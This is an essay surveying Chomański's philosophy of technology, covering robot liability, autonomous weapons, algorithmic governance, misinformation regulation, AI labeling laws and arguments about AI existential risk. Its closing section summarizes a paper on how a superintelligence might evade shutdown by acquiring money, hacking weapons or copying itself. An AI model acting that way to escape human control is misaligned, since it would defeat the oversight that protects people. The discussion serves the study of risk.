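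In "Liability for Robots: Sidestepping the Gaps" (2021), Chomański starts with the question of who should compensate people for harm done by robots. He borrows the legal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, under which employers pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, and adds the principle that the more control someone has over a machine, the more they should pay for what it does. If a designer builds a machine to obey, liability for everything it does falls first on the designer and then on the buyer who gives it orders. If the designer instead gives the machine an "open future", meaning that it can revise its own highest goals, its employer pays only for harm it does on the job, as with a human employee. The machine might pay for other harm from its own assets.

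Suppose a shopping mall uses a security robot whose manufacturer promised that it would never touch anyone, and the robot hits a bystander in the face. The mall pays, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The victim can also sue the manufacturer for "negligent training", as people in the United States already sue over badly trained security guards. A court doesn't have to decide whether the robot is conscious in either case. Companies could shift the cost by contract or buy insurance, and insurers would press for safer designs.

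Chomański would put compensating victims of crime ahead of punishment. He argues that when punishment is unlikely to achieve retribution, the law should concentrate on compensating the victim. On this view, it is better for a farmer to pay for the injuries his ox causes than for a court to try the ox. He compares this approach to the medieval *wergild*, a payment to the victim or the victim's family for an injury or a killing.

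The scheme, however, rewards designers for giving up control. A firm that lets its robot revise its own goals faces less liability than one that keeps the robot obedient, and a person injured by the robot outside work may find that it owns nothing to pay damages with. Chomański answers that nobody would hire a dangerous robot and that victims could still sue for negligent training. But a negligence suit requires that someone was careless, and in the hardest cases everyone took proper care. Compulsory insurance would help more, but the desire for retribution that Danaher describes would remain, since a grieving family may not regard a payment as justice.

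### Accepting blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard want a particular human being, not a machine or an organization, to be morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They propose a "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or deploy the weapon accept responsibility in advance for its unpredictable acts, knowing the risk. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this only for non-lethal uses, and want audits, analyses of risks and benefits, and procedures for putting mistakes right.

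In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Chomański suspects that an officer who took the gambit and lost would often face no consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomański also cites Amnesty International's finding that the American military justice system lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when their own conduct may be in question. Outsiders are unlikely to press the matter, since voters and politicians know little about foreign policy and, according to the political scientist Richard Hanania, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

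If the military did enforce responsibility, Chomański expects that officials would leave a weapon unused even when it might save lives, because they would be blamed for harm it caused but not for harm it could have prevented. He compares them to drug regulators. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

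Chomański acknowledges that soldiers differ from drug regulators, so he adds the case of United Nations peacekeepers. After peacekeepers failed to stop the massacre of about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, the UN permitted most of its missions to use lethal force to protect civilians. Peacekeepers still hardly ever use it, and two legal scholars he quotes list fear of penalties for acting among the reasons. Chomański does not propose abandoning the gambit, but he wants researchers to compare how often armies would wrongly use these weapons, and how often they would wrongly hold back, under each system of responsibility.

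Taddeo and Blanchard could accept most of Chomański's first criticism. They accept the use of an autonomous weapon only if someone takes meaningful responsibility for it. If the Pentagon cannot make anyone do so, then by their standard it should not deploy the weapon. Chomański's evidence then supports keeping these weapons out of use until military justice improves.

*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* examines a similar proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens and raises a difficulty that better institutions would not remove. It argues that accepting responsibility in advance could at most make someone answerable, meaning that they owe others an explanation, and could not make them liable to blame or punishment. An officer who signed a form accepting responsibility would have to explain the disaster, but the signature alone would not make them deserve a demotion for it.

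### Rule by algorithm

Governments also use algorithms to help decide who stays in jail before trial or which families to investigate for child abuse. Danaher calls such a system algocracy, or rule by algorithm, and in 2016 set out an argument that it threatens the legitimacy of government. According to the argument, citizens must be able to understand public decisions and take an informed part in them, but many algorithms are opaque, so decisions based on them lack legitimacy. In "Legitimacy and automated decisions", Chomanski (2022) weakens the argument to make it more plausible. In his version, opacity is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other considerations may outweigh it.

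He then argues that publishing an algorithm is not enough. If the city of Springfield had to consult its residents before changing a law, and held the meeting somewhere they could reach only by helicopter, everyone would be allowed to attend but few could afford to. Learning to understand an algorithm also takes time and money, and most voters have little reason to do it because a single vote changes almost nothing. The people most subject to these systems are often the least able to spare either. He concludes that a government has a presumptive duty not to use an algorithm unless the people it is most likely to affect can realistically come to understand how it works.

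The second half of the paper argues in the opposite direction. The imaginary Queen Oona judges criminal cases, and like real judges she is biased and sometimes harsher when she is hungry. She begins to consult a sage who never explains her advice, and independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. They then find that the sage alone is even more accurate, so Oona defers to her whenever they disagree. Chomański thinks people should welcome each change, because they would accept it if Oona developed an equally accurate instinct that she could not put into words, and deferring to the sage is no less transparent.

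Human judges are also less transparent than they appear. In one study, they said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. The evidence that algorithms are more accurate is good but not uniform. One well-known study found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, did no better than people without expertise. Later researchers replicated the result, but also found the program did better than people under conditions closer to those in real courts.

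Chomański reconciles the two halves by observing that most voters already don't understand how their governments make decisions. They may lose little if an algorithm takes part, so he suggests judging algocracy by whether it improves outcomes. This standard largely undoes the duty he defended earlier, because poor residents who cannot understand an algorithm would have a complaint only if it worked badly.

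*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy, which concerns why those in control are entitled to decide, with accuracy or efficiency. Chomański's conclusion seems to share this mistake. A stranger who guessed verdicts more accurately than a court would still have no right to send anyone to prison. Oona's story hides this difficulty because she is already queen. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* is closer to Chomański's view, since it denies that opacity alone makes a government illegitimate. It argues that the wrong lies in the violations of the public's rights that opacity leads to.

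On that view, a defendant's ability to challenge a decision matters more than whether the average voter understands it. A lawyer can appeal against a judge's stated reasons even if they were not the judge's real ones, but the sage gives no reasons. Chomański also assumes that more accurate decisions will not be more biased. That assumption may matter more than opacity for the marginalized communities he worries about in the first half of the paper.

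## Arguments about regulating AI, online speech and existential risk

Chomański usually grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a technology does some harm. He then asks whether a law would reduce that harm in practice, given how politicians would write it, how officials would enforce it and how people would react to it. In "The Missing Ingredient in the Case for Regulating Big Tech" (2021), for example, he argues that critics who don't trust technology companies to follow their own ethics codes must explain why lawmakers and regulators would behave any better.

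### Moral machines and the 2023 pause

An artificial moral agent is a machine that can make moral decisions, such as a care robot that decides whether to override a patient who refuses medicine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that machine ethicists had not yet given good reasons for building such machines and that commercial development should stop until they did.

In "Should Moral Machines be Banned?" (2020), Chomański argues that weak reasons for building moral machines do not justify a moratorium on them. People can normally make and sell things without first proving that the world needs them, and John Rawls counted the freedom to choose an occupation among the goods every citizen needs. If sellers might mislead buyers by calling a machine "moral", governments have milder remedies than a ban. He argues that a ban to protect buyers who know what they are getting is paternalistic and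 therefore needs a stronger defense.

He also considers Shannon Vallor's worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making those decisions themselves. He expects that people will come to regard machines as better moral reasoners only if the machines can explain their reasoning, and that people will still have to examine that reasoning, much as the public argues with philosophy professors. This seems optimistic, since drivers rarely check the route their navigation software picks, even when it is on the screen.

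Formosa and Ryan also answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but they make the larger claim that, all things considered, there are strong reasons to keep developing moral machines responsibly. Chomański needs only a presumption in favor of letting people sell them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute replied in its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers. It argued that people and companies are already doing harm with the AI systems they deploy, and that regulators should make them more open and accountable and stop them from exploiting workers. Chomanski (2023) objects to both documents in *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*. Drawing on what he calls simple insights from political philosophy and economics, he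 argues that real-world constraints leave their recommendations "severely underargued".

That is a modest verdict, since a badly defended policy may still be a good one. The objection also seems to weaken one institute's case more than the other's. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on how people use AI within a country broadly feasible, but thinks the structure of the global industry weakens the usual tools for regulating the development of ever more capable systems. If he is right, concerns about feasibility count heavily against a pause, which works only if rival companies and countries all stop, but much less against a national law that makes companies disclose what their systems do.

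### Five questions about misinformation

Chomanski developed this kind of argument furthest in his grant project on political misinformation, a term he applies to true but misleading claims as well as false ones. NCN's description of the project lists five questions:

1. May governments make social media companies attach fact-checks and source reliability labels to content?
2. May they require measures that come before the content, such as "inoculating" users against misinformation or nudging them to think critically?
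3. May they make companies show people political content they disagree with?
4. If governments may not require these things, do companies still have a duty to act against misinformation?
5. Would it be desirable and feasible to make social media more like prediction markets, which reward accuracy?

*Regulating Misinformation* (2024) rejects compulsory fact-checks, source labels and exposure to opposing views. It takes no position on what companies should do voluntarily. It also leaves open whether governments may require inoculation and nudges, which seem to have moderately positive effects.

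### The mayor and the conspiracy theorist

Chomański begins with a story by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who describes arguing in vain with a relative, Ostinato, about vaccines and the September 11 attacks. Chomański adds a mayor, Prepotente, who threatens to fine Massimo, or even put him in a cage, unless he keeps trying. Suppose also that no evidence about vaccines can change how confident Ostinato is in his beliefs. The mayor is then forcing Massimo to speak for no benefit, which seems unjust. If most people respond to political facts roughly as Ostinato does, a government that forces companies to publish corrections is also forcing them to speak for no benefit.

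The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people are politically irrational, meaning that they don't form political beliefs in ways that tend to lead to the truth.
2. If so, debunking political claims will very likely not make people better informed or lead them to make better-informed choices.
3. A government is justified in passing a law only if it has good reason to think that the law will probably achieve its goals.
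4. So governments are not justified in requiring companies to debunk political claims.

Chomański borrows his explanation of political irrationality from the economist Bryan Caplan and others. Since a single vote changes so little, a false political belief does a voter almost no harm, while sharing their friends' beliefs brings approval and a sense of being a decent person. In a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, people's views of a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party they thought supported it, though they denied that this had influenced them. Chomański expects corrections to work better when people suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, as they do when choosing a job or a partner.

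He supports the premise about laws with two cases. In one, a man threatens a boat's owner so that he can use the boat to save someone from drowning. In the other, he threatens a reliquary's owner so that he can calm the sea with a magic ritual. Only the use of the boat seems justified, and the only difference is the chance of success.

These cases support a weaker rule than the one Chomański uses. If the boat leaked and reached a drowning swimmer only one time in five, most people would still let the man take it, even though he would probably fail. The passage he quotes from Michael Huemer also weighs a policy's expected benefits against its drawbacks, without requiring success to be likely. By that standard, a fact-check with only minor drawbacks that corrected one reader in ten might be worth requiring.

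Chomański considers the reply that a law requiring fact-checks would at least express a commitment to truthful debate. He compares people who defend the law this way to a teacher who makes students memorize long passages of *Hamlet*, learns that this puts them off Shakespeare, and continues because the method expresses a love of Shakespeare. He adds that many citizens would take compulsory fact-checks as a sign that the government distrusts them.

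### How well fact-checks work

The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. Chomański cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and colleagues, who found that fact-checking has weak effects on beliefs, and that these become negligible as experiments more closely resemble real life. In a 2022 field experiment, Kevin Aslett and colleagues put reliability labels on news sources in people's feeds and found no measurable improvement, on average, in what people read or believed. Chomański acknowledges contrary results, including a 2022 study by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood in which fact-checks clearly made beliefs more accurate. He suggests that people accept corrections about single events, such as who committed a particular robbery, more easily than those about whole groups.

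Newer experiments are less favorable to Chomański's theory. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), Lee, Seo and colleagues showed 110 liberals and 106 conservatives real and fake headlines, some of the fake ones with warnings from a "Blue" or a "Red" fact-checker. Warnings from both sides made people think the fake headlines were less accurate, and the effect was larger when a headline suited the reader's own politics. Chomański's theory predicts the opposite, since partisans should most want to keep believing these claims, though readers may have believed them more to begin with.

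*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 Americans checked headlines with chatbots. The researchers gave each chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant by restricting its news sources and telling it which ideology to reflect. After the conversation, people trusted false headlines less and true ones more, even when the chatbot's slant opposed their own politics. But wrong or inconclusive answers from the chatbots also changed people's trust. This gives governments a different reason for caution, because a compulsory correction that persuades people does damage when it is mistaken.

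Both experiments measured reactions to corrections that researchers showed people, and the chatbot users had to ask at least one question about each headline. But someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a correction. Chomański also points out that volunteers may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, and that participants' friends aren't watching when they change their minds.

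His suggestion that corrections may backfire and strengthen false beliefs has weaker support. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found the effect was not robust, and they did not observe it themselves.

Chomanski cites two 2020 studies, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues and by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues, to show that corrections leave people's political attitudes unchanged. But as Lee and colleagues report, both studies also found that corrections reduced false beliefs, even among supporters of the politician who had made the claims. Chomanski says that people become better informed when a smaller share of their beliefs is misleading, so by his own definition the corrections made these people better informed. The evidence suggests that fact-checks somewhat improve the beliefs of people who read them but rarely change votes. Whether a law requiring fact-checks would fail therefore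 depends on whether its supporters want to improve beliefs or change votes.

Chomański uses the same reasoning against laws that would break up political bubbles, such as bans on personalized political advertising. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that such advertising splits citizens into separate realities and makes healthy debate harder. He replies that meeting opponents online does little to moderate people's views, and he cites several studies in which it made them more partisan. He describes this evidence as ambiguous at best, which is enough for his argument because he thinks anyone who wants to use force must show that it will work.

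He also suggests that governments could act without compelling anyone to speak, by publishing corrections themselves, teaching media literacy, or adopting Caplan's idea of paying citizens who do well on an annual test of political knowledge. If political irrationality makes compulsory fact-checks ineffective, it should make official corrections ineffective too. Paying people for right answers is more promising because it changes the incentives he blames for the problem.

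### Betting on the truth

Chomanski (2025), in *Why the marketplace of ideas needs more markets*, argues that social media platforms should drop third-party fact-checks, which he considers ineffective and biased, and rely on prediction markets run by their users. In such a market, traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if official figures show that crime rose this year. A price of 30 cents means, roughly, that traders think the chance is 30%. Anyone who believes the price is too low can profit by buying, and those who trade out of party loyalty tend to lose money to those who don't. Works in Progress' *Markets in fact-checking* (2023) had already made a similar proposal, with the same aim of exposing deceptive claims without political bias or curbs on free speech.

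A market can only pay out if someone decides what happened. That is easy for an election result but difficult for a claim that is true but misleading, which Chomanski also counts as misinformation. Whoever settles such a bet is doing a fact-checker's job and may face the same accusations of bias. Most users would never trade and would only see a price next to a post. If Chomanski is right about political irrationality, they would probably dismiss that price when it doesn't suit them. Markets may therefore produce better verdicts without making people more willing to accept them.

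Citing bias, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers. By April it had done so in the United States, where it was testing notes written by users instead. On X, people can ask a chatbot to check a post. Chomański and his colleagues cite early research suggesting that demand for these checks is growing among both Democrats and Republicans, though Republicans tend to choose Grok, a chatbot its developer configured to be "not woke".

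### Labels on AI-generated politics

Chomański and Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium, extended the argument to AI in *Automated Propaganda* (2025). They oppose laws requiring labels on political content that AI generates or bots spread. They argue that the fact that a bot wrote a post is itself political information, so people will reason badly about it. They also think people have overstated the threat from coordinated disinformation campaigns, with or without AI.

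Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal, arguing that labels could improve what people know and help them respect one another's self-expression. But he wants public platforms to enforce the duty to label, so a reader could accept that proposal and still oppose a law requiring labels.

The European Union has now passed such a law. Its rules took effect in August 2026 and exempt personal content and obvious satire, according to Engadget's *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2*. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that they also cover AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including politics.

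Research summarized by AlgoSoc, a Dutch program that studies algorithms and society, partly supports Chomański and Lauwaert. Labels on news and political content tend to make people think it less credible, whatever its quality, so a label can make them doubt an accurate article as much as a fabricated one. The law's supporters have a different aim. Tech Policy Press' *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience* argues that voters can't judge information properly without knowing what they are looking at. A label could meet that aim even if it didn't improve the quality of debate, provided that the people with the most to hide used it.

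PhilArchive lists two papers on privacy by Chomanski and Lauwaert. "Digital privacy and the law" (2024) warns that public ignorance and apathy about privacy create a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. "Online consent" argues that clicking "agree" on an unread privacy policy is mostly unproblematic, because people have a right not to know. In a paper on the attention economy, Chomanski asks whether it is wrong to direct people's attention in ways they would not choose, and looks for a right that would explain why.

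### Three arguments about existential risk

Chomański also wrote a paper with six colleagues about existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean the risk of human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they reconstruct three arguments that critics have made mostly in the media, and find none of them convincing.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as bias and violations of privacy, in four ways. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

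Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though some trade-offs may exist. Their examples show that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians might have done without the talk of extinction.

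The Argument from Human Frailty claims that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or poor regulation. It adds that society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, which would also reduce the risk from AI, and concludes that there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The seven authors reply that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. They also doubt that every disaster would involve a failing, since separate teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that also counts as a failing, then every technological accident involves human frailty and the claim is no help in deciding what to do. The authors accept that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but not that it would make other research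 unnecessary.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could decline to build it, as Steven Pinker suggests in his version of the argument ("don't build one"). They could also keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these chances come too late, because a superintelligence could acquire money, hack into weapons systems or copy itself before anyone shut it down. Not building it is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and then cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do so, and point out that no AI lab joined the pause proposed in 2023.

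They reason that labs that would not pause when generative AI still earned little are unlikely to act responsibly when far more is at stake. But one refusal is limited evidence, because a lab that saw no need to pause in 2023 might still pause once it recognized a danger.

The paper can be reconciled with *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*, even though one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Chomanski had criticized. The seven say that concern about extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, but a person can think that a risk deserves serious attention and still find the case for a particular remedy weak. They do not endorse a specific law, and their doubts about whether competing labs would cooperate also apply to a pause.

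The harder question is how likely a remedy must be to succeed when the stakes are this high. The seven suggest that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to superintelligence, and that drastic steps may be necessary. In his work on misinformation, Chomański requires a high probability that a law will achieve its goals. That rule would forbid a pause with a one-in-five chance of preventing extinction, which many people would think well worth trying. He could answer that a failed pause also does harm, for example if careful developers stop and reckless ones don't. But he would then be weighing expected harms against expected benefits, and a pause that will probably fail could still pass that test.
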